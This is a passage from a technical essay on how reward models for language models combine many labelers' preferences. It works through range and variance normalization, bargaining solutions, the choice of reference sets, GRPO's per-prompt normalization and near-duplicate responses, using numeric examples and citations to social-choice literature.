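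Experiments tested these ideas on choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses (the Community Alignment data), fitting a separate Bradley-Terry reward to each person. On the chatbot data, both the pooled model and the model that maximizes average welfare left some people worse off than a coin flip would. Floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

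The researchers also report how much lower average welfare would be under a lottery with equal chances for all labelers than under the model that maximizes it. Pooled training approaches this lottery if everyone labels equally often and always gives the same answer to the same comparison.

| Data | Welfare lost | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points |
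| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points |

The lottery loses welfare because it sometimes follows the minority, which a real model with a strong tilt towards reward would do less often. The welfare formula corresponds to λ = 1. With equal label counts in the opening example, average welfare is 0.009 at λ = 1 and 0.095 at λ = 20, out of a possible 0.1. When the second group supplies 55% of the labels, average welfare is −0.005 at λ = 1 and −0.073 at λ = 20, so a strong tilt does more harm than a weak one once label counts have reversed the ranking.

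Estimates of one labeler's effect on another are much less reliable than these totals. When the researchers split each person's comparisons in half and estimated the effects from each half, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90 for kidney allocation, where each person had answered hundreds of questions, but only 0.39 for the chatbot data and 0.08 for the trolley problems.

### The unit of welfare

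Like Aouad and colleagues, Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi and assume the same choice noise for everyone, so their calculation measures welfare in logits. Suppose the second group in the example is twice as noisy and prefers B by 2 on a scale that is comparable between people. Its choices stay the same, but the average reward now favors B by 0.2. Every label's effect on welfare then changes sign, and the weights that maximize average welfare give zero weight to the first group instead of the second.

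The number of comparisons a person labels also affects the scale of their estimated rewards. The researchers fit each person's rewards with a penalty that shrinks the weights towards zero, and it shrinks them more for people with fewer comparisons. If a labeler prefers A by 1 logit, a standard penalty of this kind would give an estimate of about 0.80 from 20 comparisons and 0.98 from 200. A developer who averages these estimates with equal weights therefore still gives somewhat more influence to people who labeled more comparisons.

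## Range and variance normalization worked through on one example

A developer who has estimated each labeler's rewards separately need not accept the logit as everyone's unit. They can rescale each person's rewards first, using a rule that depends only on those rewards, and then add. Range normalization replaces r_i(y) with

(r_i(y) − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward),

so that each labeler's worst response gets 0 and their best gets 1. Variance normalization replaces it with

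(r_i(y) − average reward) / (standard deviation of rewards),

so that everyone's rewards have a standard deviation of 1. Both rules also cancel choice noise, because noise shrinks a labeler's fitted rewards, their range and their standard deviation in the same proportion. A labeler who is equally noisy on every pair therefore loses no influence.

### Two labelers and five responses

| | A | B | C | D | E |
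|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1's rewards | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Labeler 2's rewards | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Range:** labeler 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Labeler 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Variance:** labeler 1 | 2.69 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Labeler 2 | 0 | 2.14 | 1.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.69 | 2.41 | 2.20 | 0.27 | 0 |

Both labelers have a range of 10, so range normalization divides all the rewards by 10 and B wins. The standard deviations are 3.72 for labeler 1 and 4.66 for labeler 2. Dividing by those makes A the winner. (The variance rows skip the subtraction of each person's average, which would lower all five totals by the same 1.51.)

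When the choice moves from B to A, labeler 1 gains nine points and labeler 2 loses ten. A wins if labeler 1's weight is more than 10/9, or about 1.11, times labeler 2's. Range normalization gives the two labelers equal weights, so B wins, while variance normalization gives labeler 1 a weight 1.25 times as large as labeler 2's, so A wins.

The two normalizations differ because the range depends only on a person's best and worst responses, while the standard deviation also depends on how many responses lie near each end. If a labeler scores some responses 0 and the rest 1, with a share p at 1, their range is always 1, but their standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is one half. Labeler 1 singles out one response in five, while Labeler 2 likes two and dislikes three. Labeler 2's split is closer to even, so their standard deviation is larger and variance normalization gives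 them less weight.

The effect grows with more responses. Out of a hundred responses, someone who likes one has a standard deviation of 0.10, and someone who likes fifty has 0.50, so variance normalization gives the first person five times the second person's weight. The standard deviation is the same if liked and disliked responses are swapped, so a person who accepts ninety-nine responses and objects to one gets the same fivefold weight. That would help a labeler who objects only to the one response that mocks their religion.

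The two rules also produce totals of different sizes, so a developer who switches between them has to choose λ again. At λ = 20, with all five responses equally likely under the base model, a model trained on the range totals would give B 79% of the time, and one trained on the variance totals would give A 99.6% of the time.

### The argument for range normalization

Economists call the sum of range-normalized utilities relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived it in *Relative Utilitarianism* by revising the conditions behind Arrow's impossibility theorem. One condition is that society must rank two options using only people's preferences between those two. They argue that this condition must be dropped if comparisons between people are to rest on preferences. To judge that one person prefers A to B more strongly than another prefers B to A, we need to know how each of them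 ranks A and B against other options.

Dhillon and Mertens mainly remove the part of the condition that stops society from responding to preference intensity. Their weakened versions of Arrow's axioms, applied to preferences over lotteries, leave only one rule, which normalizes each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them.

Karni and Weymark start from Harsanyi's theorem instead and measure strength of preference by probability. If the rewards are lottery utilities, labeler 1 is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of A and a 90% chance of E. Getting A instead of B is therefore worth as much to labeler 1 as a 90-percentage-point increase in the chance of getting their favorite response rather than their worst. For labeler 2, getting B instead of A is worth a 100-point increase.

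They add an axiom called impartiality to Harsanyi's premises. If two people disagree about two lotteries, their preferences are equally strong by this measure, and everyone else is indifferent, then society must be indifferent too. Labeler 1 prefers response A to response C by 90 points, and labeler 2 prefers C to A by 90 points, so A and C must tie. B is just as good as C for labeler 1 and better for labeler 2, so B must beat C, and therefore A as well.

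The general proof starts from Harsanyi's theorem, by which society maximizes a weighted sum of the 0-to-1 utilities. When two people have opposed preferences of equal strength d, society is indifferent, so one person's weight times d equals the other's weight times d, and the weights are equal. The condition that makes Harsanyi's weights unique also guarantees that every pair of people has such a conflict, since mixing two lotteries can shrink the stronger preference until it matches the weaker one.

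The proof would also work with another unit. If a developer measured strength of preference in standard deviations, the same axiom and algebra would give equal weights on variance-normalized utilities. A and C would no longer tie, because labeler 1's preference for A would be 2.42 standard deviations and labeler 2's preference for C only 1.93. The theorem therefore supports range normalization only for someone who already accepts the 0-to-1 measure of strength.

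Karni and Weymark offer three reasons for that measure, all of which they call contentious. Probability differences are a natural gauge of intensity, they make the utilities of lotteries easy to compute, and two claims of equal strength stay equal when both people's lotteries are mixed in the same proportions. The last two hold for any utility that averages over lotteries, so they are not reasons to prefer the range to the standard deviation. Karni and Weymark's underlying assumption is a moral one from Robbins, that everyone should be treated as having the same capacity for well-being, whether or not they do.

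Karni made the same assumption about levels in an earlier axiomatization, from 1998, in which everyone is equally well off with their best outcome, equally badly off with their worst, and equally well off with any given gamble between the two.

Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, considers how to divide resources and concludes that each person's weight should be the inverse of the greatest utility they could get from them. His key axiom is that giving everything to one person is exactly as bad as giving everything to another. When the resource is bread, a dictator leaves everyone else with nothing, and the axiom yields these inverse weights. But several people can enjoy the same response at once. In the example, always producing A gives the labelers 10 and 0, while always producing B gives them 1 and 10. If these two dictatorships are equally bad, labeler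 1's weight must be 1.11 times labeler 2's. Applied to texts, Segal's axiom makes A and B tie and does not produce range normalization.

Karni and Weymark do not claim that their result is a compelling reason to make collective decisions this way. They concede that adding a response can change how two others rank. *Fair Utilitarianism* remarks that utilities normalized to run from 0 to 1 have appeared in the literature many times and been "criticized almost as often".

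### The argument for variance normalization

The fullest case for variance normalization began with a problem in moral philosophy. Someone unsure which moral theory is true might weight each theory by how likely they think it is and pick the action with the best average score. To do that, they have to compare how much is at stake according to each theory, although the theories have no common unit. In 2000, Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available actions as equally good according to every theory and the worst as equally bad, which amounts to range normalization. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord object that this gives some theories far too much influence on the decision.

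Their example is Sophie, who has 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist theory that sorts all actions into permitted and forbidden. The best outcome in her utilitarianism is ten billion happy lives, and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie could save her family by lying, which the absolutist theory forbids. Saving a few lives covers a tiny fraction of the utilitarian range, but the difference between lying and not lying covers the whole range of the absolutist theory. Under range normalization, Sophie shouldn't lie, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were one in a hundred million.

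Labelers can differ in the same way. One might regard every response as either acceptable or unacceptable. Another might find most responses similar, apart from a few that are superb or terrible. The utilities of an ordinary pair of responses often differ by the first labeler's whole range but by almost none of the second's, so under range normalization the first labeler's preference decides. In the example, labeler 2 is a mild case of the first type and labeler 1 is a mild case of the second.

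Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think a good rule should give equal influence to theories with equal credence, and they make this precise in two ways. The first is geometric. A labeler's five rewards are the coordinates of a point in five-dimensional space. A labeler who is indifferent between all responses has five equal coordinates, so adding their rewards never changes the winner. The distance from a labeler's point to the nearest point of complete indifference measures that labeler's influence.

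For labeler 1, the nearest such point has all five coordinates equal to their average, 2.6. The squared differences add up to 69.2, so the distance is √69.2, or about 8.3. Labeler 2's distance is √108.8, or about 10.4. Each distance is √5 times that labeler's standard deviation, so making the distances equal also makes the standard deviations equal.

Variance normalization gives each labeler the same total squared deviation from their mean utility. For Labeler 1, 79% of that total comes from A. For Labeler 2, 35% comes from B, 25% from C, and the remaining 40% from the three responses below their mean.

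This argument depends on using Euclidean distance. Summing the absolute differences instead gives distances of 10 and 19 and leads to a rule based on the average distance from the median. Taking only the largest difference gives a distance of 5 for each labeler, which is half the range, so this version of equal say supports range normalization. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer Euclidean distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they admit that it is not obviously the right choice.

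Their second argument uses voting power, the chance that a voter decides an election when nothing is known about the other votes. Suppose every pair of responses y and z is equally likely to be in close contention. A little extra weight on labeler i changes the lead of y over z in proportion to r_i(y) − r_i(z). This changes the winner only if the lead was smaller than the change, so the labeler's chance of deciding the winner is proportional to the size of the gap between their rewards for y and z. Equalizing this chance across labelers means equalizing their average gap between two responses, which is 4.0 for labeler 1 and 5.8 for labeler 2.

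But a decisive voter's gain is again the size of the gap, so the expected benefit from extra weight is proportional to the gap squared. Averaged over the ten pairs, the squared gap is 34.6 for labeler 1 and 54.4 for labeler 2, each 2.5 times the labeler's variance. Variance normalization makes this average 2.5 for both. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively settle on this rule because the versions of both arguments that they consider most natural support it.

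### Equal in what sense?

Other rules equalize different quantities. Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that range normalization has no special claim to fairness, since one could just as well set the utility of each person's worst option to 0 and scale their utilities to sum to 1. When everyone has the same options, this equalizes the distance from the worst option to the average. Andrew Sepielli asked why one shouldn't equalize the distance from the average to the best option instead. The table shows how each rule affects the two labelers.

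| What the rule equalizes | Labeler 1 | Labeler 2 | Labeler 1's weight relative to labeler 2's | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average to best | 7.4 | 6.2 | 0.84 | B |
| Worst to best (range) | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | B |
| Standard deviation | 3.72 | 4.66 | 1.25 | A |
| Average gap between two responses | 4.0 | 5.8 | 1.45 | A |
| Worst to average | 2.6 | 3.8 | 1.46 | A |
| Average distance from the median | 2.0 | 3.8 | 1.90 | A |

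Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have a good argument against rules that equalize the distance from the average reward to the best or worst one. If one labeler likes only one of five responses and another dislikes only one, their rewards are mirror images. Equalizing the distance from the average to the best response gives the second labeler four times the weight of the first, and equalizing the distance from the worst to the average does the reverse. Nobody has offered a reason to treat likes and dislikes so differently.

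The remaining four rules all treat mirror images alike, but they still disagree about A and B. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that range normalization is the only way to compare people if utility means strength of preference, but the other three rules use the same information and are just as well defined. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search had in a certain sense failed because it produced no clear winner. He also notes that people can manipulate any such rule by lying, unless the rule lets one person decide everything.

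The voting argument comes closest to explaining why equality matters, because it concerns what each person can expect to gain from their influence. But it measures that gain in normalized units. If labeler 2 cares ten times as much as labeler 1 about every response, a normalized gain of 2.5 is worth ten times as much to labeler 2, yet the argument reaches the same conclusion. Equal say here means equal influence over the result, which does not establish that people benefit equally.

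It doesn't give the two labelers equal results either. With B, labeler 1 gets a tenth of their range and labeler 2 gets all of theirs. With A, labeler 1 gets all of their range and labeler 2 gets none of theirs.

### Bargaining instead of a common unit

In 1950 John Nash proposed a bargaining solution for two people who can agree on any outcome, or on a lottery between outcomes, and who get a fixed starting point if they fail to agree. His solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over the starting point. Tripling one person's utilities triples every product without changing which outcome is best, so the solution needs no common unit. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative, which finds the most each person could gain without leaving the other below the starting point and then gives both people the same fraction of their own maximum.

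A language model can carry out either solution by producing A with probability p and B otherwise. Labeler 1 then gets 1 + 9p on average and labeler 2 gets 10 − 10p. If failure to agree would leave each labeler with their worst response, worth 0, Nash's solution maximizes the product (1 + 9p)(10 − 10p), which gives p = 4/9. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution makes the two average rewards equal, since both maximum gains are 10, which gives p = 9/19. Changing the rewards for failure to agree can change these probabilities.

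| Starting point | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Each labeler gets their worst response | A 44%, B 56% | A 47%, B 53% |
| The base model, with all five responses equally likely | A 40%, B 60% | A 40%, B 60% |
| The favorite of a labeler drawn at random | A 50%, B 50% | A 50%, B 50% |

Armstrong classes both solutions as collective normalizations, meaning that a person's weight depends on everyone's preferences, not just their own. A mixture of A and B can maximize a weighted sum only if the sum ranks A and B equally, which requires labeler 1's weight to be 1.11 times labeler 2's. Every mixture of A and B then has the same total, so the sum alone cannot pick out 44% or 47%. The bargaining solutions can select a particular mixture because they also depend on how the gains are divided, which goes beyond what Harsanyi's theorem provides.

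They avoid choosing a unit for each person, but they require choosing a zero. Anyone who controls that choice can benefit greatly. If labeler 1 could credibly threaten to lower labeler 2's starting point from 0 to −10, Nash's solution would raise the share of A from 44% to 94%. Labelers can't threaten one another while they compare texts, but a developer who sets the starting point gives somebody the same advantage. The base model's responses are a natural starting point, although they already suit some people's tastes better than others'.

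### Should someone who cares little get the same range?

A third labeler, added to the example, is indifferent between B, C, D and E and prefers A to each of them by a tenth of a logit, so they would pick A over any one of them about 52.5% of the time. The plain sum of the three labelers' rewards favors B by 11 to 10.1. Range normalization turns the third labeler's tenth of a logit into a full point, and A wins by 2.0 to 1.1. Under variance normalization A wins by more, 5.19 to 2.41. If the third labeler were exactly indifferent, neither rule could be applied to them, because it would mean dividing by zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such a person's scores unchanged. A labeler who is exactly indifferent therefore has no influence, while one with an almost imperceptible preference has as much as the labeler with the strongest preference.

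Whether that is acceptable depends on what the normalization is for, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes:

- It might describe how much people really gain and lose. Few people would believe this of the third labeler, or think that nobody ever has more at stake than anybody else.
- It might be a fairness rule that deliberately overrides the facts, for instance to stop a person with extremely strong preferences from deciding everything.
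- If there are no facts about how people's utilities compare, it might simply be an equitable way to reach agreement.

They don't choose between the three, and they disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They also raise the objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory. Labelers, however, can reasonably complain that the model ignored them, so the fairness argument is stronger for people than for the moral theories it was first made for. The case for treating stakes as equal is weaker. A patient who could be harmed by a wrong dose and a reader who dislikes bullet points both have a worst response, and giving these the same score is hard to defend as a measure of welfare.

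Karni and Weymark accept a version of this consequence. They write that if there were an objective measure of well-being, their rule would not in general add it up, but argue that such a sum would favor people with a greater capacity for well-being, and that these differences have no moral significance in their approach. This is a good answer to someone who claims more influence because they feel everything more deeply, but it is less convincing when the stakes differ because of people's circumstances, as with the patient and the reader.

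A developer can reduce the problem by computing each person's range or standard deviation over many prompts instead of one. The patient's rewards could then vary widely on medical prompts and hardly at all on poems. But someone who cares little about any prompt would still get the same overall range as someone who cares a lot about all of them.

Estimation error in learned rewards makes this worse. Suppose a labeler has no preference among the five responses and flips a coin on 200 comparisons, twenty for each pair. By chance, their fitted rewards will span about half a logit on average. Both rules would scale up that half logit to count as much as labeler 1's ten logits. A developer could reduce the damage by normalizing only labelers whose rewards vary clearly more than coin flips would produce, and leaving everyone else's in logits. But that cutoff would again give little weight to people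 with mild preferences, including those who answered carefully.

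## The set of responses over which rewards are normalized

A labeler's range and standard deviation depend on the reference set, the responses over which the developer computes them. Suppose the developer in the five-response example adds a sixth response, F. Labeler 1 rates it 0, and labeler 2, who detests it, rates it −10.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1's rewards | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
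| Labeler 2's rewards | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| **Range:** labeler 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total without F | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | |

Including F doubles labeler 2's range from 10 to 20, so each of their points counts half as much, and A overtakes B. At λ = 20, with equal base probabilities, A's share of responses rises from 11% to over 99.9%, even though the model would produce F only about once in ten trillion responses.

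A wins even if F is less bad, as long as labeler 2 rates it below about −1.1. Removing a response can also change the result. If the developer drops E from the original five, labeler 1's range shrinks from 10 to 9, and A and B tie.

Variance normalization has the same weakness. It favored A before F was added, and adding F widens A's lead. But if the sixth response is instead one that labeler 1 rates −10 and labeler 2 rates 0, B wins. Only the plain sum of the rewards is unaffected by the other responses, and it favors B by 11 to 10.

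### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Many people feel that F should not affect the choice between A and B. Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, split this intuition into two conditions on the menu, meaning the options on offer. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the ranking of the menu can't depend on what people think of options outside it. Under menu independence, which they say Arrow assumed implicitly, removing an option from the menu leaves the ranking of the others unchanged.

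Range normalization has to break either menu independence or independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the developer computes ranges over the menu, it breaks the first, because adding F to the menu reverses the ranking of A and B. If the developer computes them over every possible response, it breaks the second, because labeler 2's loathing of F affects the ranking of A and B even when the model could never produce F.

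Peitler and Schlag weaken each condition in turn. The weaker versions require the rule to ignore an option only if, for each person, some mixture of the remaining options is exactly as good. D is such an option, because labeler 1 likes it as much as B, and labeler 2 likes it as much as A. F is not, because nothing else is as bad for labeler 2. If there are enough options and the rule must also meet conditions on rationality, unanimity and equal treatment, weakening menu independence leaves range normalization over the menu as the only possible rule. Weakening the other condition instead leaves range normalization over all possible options. Peitler and Schlag note that Dhillon and Mertens arrived at this second rule.

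Their argument for including unavailable options in the reference set comes from the economist David Pearce. Four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each under option x and 1,000 under option y. A fifth child has a fatal illness, which y would cure and x would not. If the reference set is just x and y, each child gives 1 to their favorite and 0 to the other, and x wins 4 to 1. Suppose the reference set also includes four unavailable options, in each of which one of the first four children dies. An extra toy then covers a tiny part of each of those children's utility ranges, while the difference between x and y still covers nearly all of the fifth child's range, so y wins easily.

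The added options help because each child's worst option is now their own death, and few people would object to treating those as equally bad. Adding F lacks this justification, because labeler 1's worst response is mildly unsatisfying and labeler 2's is detestable, yet the rule sets both to 0. The developer could add a seventh response, G, that labeler 1 detests as much as labeler 2 detests their worst response (−10) and that labeler 2 rates 0. Both ranges are then 20, and B leads again, by 1.55 to 1.5. An enlarged reference set therefore improves the comparison between people only if everyone's worst option in it is about equally bad and everyone's best is about equally good, and judging whether this holds already requires an interpersonal comparison.

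### One universal set

Relative utilitarians usually answer the objection by permanently fixing one set of options. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, states her theorem for a fixed set of options, and the rule of Dhillon and Mertens works the same way. If F belongs to that set, A beats B whether or not F is currently available, so nobody can change the result by adding or withdrawing an option.

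This makes the ranking stable, but someone still has to decide whether F belongs in the set. Karni and Weymark call reversals like the one F causes arguably unsatisfactory. They compare the problem to one with the Borda rule, under which the ranking can also depend on how many options there are.

The set of all possible responses is a poor choice for language models. It includes texts that would horrify someone, such as one that reveals labeler 2's home address to a stalker. If labeler 2 rates that text −1,000, their range is 1,010, and the gap between B and A shrinks to about a hundredth of that range. People would therefore have less influence over ordinary responses the more they fear extreme ones. Labelers also don't normally compare such texts, so the developer would be relying on a reward model's predictions far outside its training data.

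### Reference sets open to a developer

The most obvious set to use is the responses that labelers have already compared. If the developer normalizes each pair separately, every labeler gives 1 to the response they prefer and 0 to the other, as the children did with x and y. Adding these rewards gives a majority vote, which ignores how strongly each labeler prefers one response to the other.

If the developer normalizes over all the responses each labeler has seen, the result depends on which responses those were. Two people with the same tastes as labeler 2 would differ in influence by a factor of two if only one of them had seen F. People who label more responses also tend to see more extreme ones. If a labeler's rewards follow a normal distribution, the expected range is 2.3 standard deviations over 5 responses and 5.0 over 100, so the labeler who saw 100 counts less than half as much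 per logit. Variance normalization avoids this bias, because the standard deviation doesn't grow systematically with the number of responses.

A reward model fitted to one labeler can score responses that this labeler never saw, so the developer can use the same reference set for everyone. Samples from the base model are a natural choice. Suppose the base model produces F 1% of the time and the other five responses equally often. A sample of 100 then includes F with probability 63%, and range normalization picks A if F is included and B if it isn't, so the outcome depends on chance. The standard deviation weights F by its frequency, so F raises labeler 2's standard deviation only from 4.66 to about 4.84. However, this weighting also makes how much each person counts depend on what the base model tends to produce.

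Another problem with normalizing over samples from the policy in training is that the reference set changes as the model learns. The table shows variance normalization on the original five responses at three points in training. A wins when labeler 1's weight is more than 1.11 times labeler 2's.

| What the current policy produces | Labeler 1's standard deviation | Labeler 2's standard deviation | Labeler 1's weight relative to labeler 2's | Winner |
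|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five equally often | 3.72 | 4.66 | 1.25 | A |
| A 90%, the others 2.5% each | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.75 | B |
| B 90%, the others 2.5% each | 1.42 | 2.63 | 1.86 | A |

Once the model mostly produces A, nearly every response labeler 2 sees is worth 0 to them. Their standard deviation shrinks, their weight rises, and training starts to favor B. Once the model mostly produces B, the same thing happens to labeler 1. The objective would keep changing, so training might oscillate or settle on a mixture that nobody chose. Computing each person's standard deviation once, on samples from the base model, prevents this.

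### One prompt at a time, or all prompts together

In this example, three labelers compare two responses to each of two prompts. The first prompt asks about a medicine that one labeler, the patient, takes and the other two, the readers, do not. The second prompt asks for a poem. On both prompts, the patient prefers one response and the readers prefer the other. The table gives the strength of these preferences, with the two readers' strengths added together.

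| | Medical prompt: patient | Medical prompt: readers | Poem: patient | Poem: readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In logits | 6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Range normalization on each prompt | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Range normalization over both prompts | 1 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 2 |

Normalizing rewards separately on each prompt gives the patient's 6-logit preference about the medicine the same value as their 0.2-logit preference about the poem, and the readers get the response they prefer on both prompts. Normalizing over both prompts together preserves the difference in strength, so the patient gets the medical answer they prefer and the readers get the poem they prefer.

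In the second calculation, a range taken over the raw rewards would include each prompt's arbitrary shift. The developer therefore first has to set the reward of each person's lower-rated response on each prompt to 0, then divide by that person's largest reward on any prompt. To normalize by standard deviation instead, the developer first subtracts each person's average reward on each prompt.

The result then also depends on which prompts are included, and this choice matters more under variance normalization than under range normalization. Suppose we add 98 poems like the first, making 99 poems and one medical question. Under range normalization, the patient's preference on the medical question still outweighs those of two readers but not three. Under variance normalization, it outweighs those of two readers when there is one poem and 23 when there are 99. The patient is indifferent to the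 extra poems, so the standard deviation of their rewards falls and their one strong preference, once normalized, grows in proportion. This can give people who care about few things great influence over them, which may be welcome for a patient but less so for someone with a single obsession.

### What training pipelines normalize

Published pipelines have normalized rewards from the start, for reasons that have little to do with fairness between people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on human comparisons. They rescaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, explaining that comparisons leave the zero point of the rewards undetermined. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) only shifted the rewards, so that the responses their labelers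 wrote scored zero on average. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) standardized the reward to balance it against the KL penalty.

All of these operations apply to one shared reward. If that reward is a weighted sum of people's rewards, dividing it by 5 divides everyone's weight by 5 and leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged. Dividing each person's rewards by that person's own standard deviation changes those ratios, and so involves a comparison between people.

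In 2017, Christiano and colleagues fitted several reward models to different random samples of the same comparisons, normalized each model separately, and averaged them. Averaging was a way to reduce error, since all the models estimated the same reward function. If each model had been fitted to a different labeler's comparisons, the same procedure would have been variance normalization with equal weights.

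Later methods often normalize the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than expected for its prompt. Common implementations of PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, do this over a batch that mixes many prompts, so every prompt in the batch gets the same divisor. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO, which many later pipelines adopted. GRPO applies variance normalization to a shared reward one prompt at a time. It samples a group of responses to the prompt from the current policy, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation.

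In the example of the patient and the readers, the summed rewards favor the patient's medical answer by 5.2 logits and the readers' poem by 1.8. If the policy produces both responses to each prompt equally often, GRPO turns every advantage into +1 or −1. The patient's answer still ranks higher, because dividing a shared reward by a positive number can't reverse a ranking. But the medical prompt now pushes the model no harder than the poem prompt does, although its reward gap is almost three times as large. Since one network answers every prompt, training on one can undo some of what it learned on another, and people whose main concerns lie in high-stakes prompts lose some protection.

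Dividing a prompt's rewards by their standard deviation s has the same effect as replacing λ with λ/s for that prompt. If there are two responses, s is half the gap between their rewards when they are equally likely, and about a tenth of the gap when one of them has reached 99%. In terms of the original rewards, the effective tilt on that prompt is then about five times as strong as when the responses were equally likely.

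Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, have a different objection to dividing by the standard deviation. Their tasks have right and wrong answers, so the standard deviation is smallest on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and dividing by it gives those questions extra weight. With one correct answer in 16, the standard deviation is 0.24, against 0.5 when half are correct, so the division scales the advantages up about twice as much. They recommend subtracting the average without dividing. For a reward that sums people's preferences, this would also preserve the difference between prompts that matter a lot and prompts that matter little.

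### Near-duplicate responses

A reference set drawn from a language model contains many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that models concentrate their output on a few types of answer, which appear in many paraphrases, so the number of versions of an answer reflects how the developer sampled as much as what people want.

Suppose we add a paraphrase of A to the five-response example, and both labelers rate it the same as A. Labeler 1 now likes two responses out of six instead of one out of five, which is a more even split, so their standard deviation rises from 3.72 to 4.37. Labeler 2's falls slightly, from 4.66 to 4.49. Labeler 1's relative weight drops from 1.25 to 1.03, so adding the paraphrase makes A lose to B under variance normalization.

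Range normalization ignores the paraphrase, since a copy can't change anyone's best or worst. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, build this property into an axiom. If people change their minds only about options that everyone considers equivalent to some lottery over the others, the rate at which society trades one person's gains against another's must stay the same. Variance normalization satisfies their other conditions, because it respects unanimous preferences, treats people alike, and bases each person's weight on that person's preferences alone. It fails this one. Dhillon uses nearly the same axiom, and proves that with it only the combinations of utilities that lotteries can achieve matter, not how many options achieve them. (Börgers and Choo found errors in the later published version of her theorem, and they don't know whether it can be repaired.)

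Near-duplicates can also distort the rewards before any normalization. A pooled Bradley-Terry fit with a free reward for each response ranks responses by their Borda scores, or average win rates, so extra copies of one rival can change the order. Suppose 35% of labelers rank three responses A-B-C, 25% rank them A-C-B, and 40% rank them B-C-A. A beats both rivals 60% of the time, while B beats A 40% of the time and C 75% of the time. A's average win rate is therefore 60% and B's is 57.5%, but adding a copy of C raises B's average to about 63% and leaves A's at 60%.

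| Responses compared | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Fitted reward, A minus B | Share of A against B at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60% | 57.5% | +0.07 | 80% |
| A, B, C and a paraphrase of C | 60% | 63.3% | −0.11 | 11% |

No labeler has changed their mind about anything. B moves ahead because it does well against C, and C now counts twice.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that Ariel Procaccia and others proposed, which weights each response by how unusual it is. The responses are treated as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the probability that a point drawn at random from that space is closer to it than to any other response in the set. The Bradley-Terry loss then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses, and a small penalty discourages large rewards. C and its paraphrase are almost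 at the same point, so they split the region that C had to itself. If A, B and C had a third of the space each, C and its paraphrase now have a sixth each, and apart from the effect of the penalty, the fit returns to its original rewards, with A's the highest.

Procaccia's theorem guarantees that adding a close enough copy of a response has an arbitrarily small effect on the other rewards and gives the copy a reward close to the original's. The theorem assumes that people's choice frequencies change gradually as the text moves through the space, so that similar texts get similar judgments. The same weights could be used to compute each labeler's standard deviation. In the five-response example, A and its paraphrase would share A's weight, and the standard deviations would return to 3.72 and 4.66. Nash learning, which skips the reward, gives weaker protection. Halpern and colleagues note that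 exact copies don't affect the policy it aims for, but approximate copies can.

The weights depend on how the developer maps texts to points, measures distance and bounds the space. Suppose A, B and C are at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. If the space runs from 0 to 2, the weights are 25%, 50% and 25%, and A ranks first. If it runs from 0 to 10, C is the nearest response to every point beyond 1.5 and gets 85% of the weight, and B ranks first, even though the responses, the labelers and their choices are the same.

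The measure of distance also determines whose distinctions count. A polite and a rude version of the same advice are near-duplicates to someone who wants only the information, but very different responses to someone who minds rudeness. Two answers that differ by a single digit in a dose may be very close together in a space built from general language statistics, so they would share one weight even though a nurse would notice the difference.

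## Methods that learn separate rewards and then add them

Range and variance normalization need an estimate of each labeler's rewards, and several methods published since 2024 supply one. They keep each person's or group's comparisons separate, fit a reward to each set, and combine the rewards by a formula that the developer chooses. Anyone can inspect the formula, but the unit in which each reward is measured is usually set less conspicuously, for example by a condition that the designers added so that the estimates would converge.

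### A limit on strength

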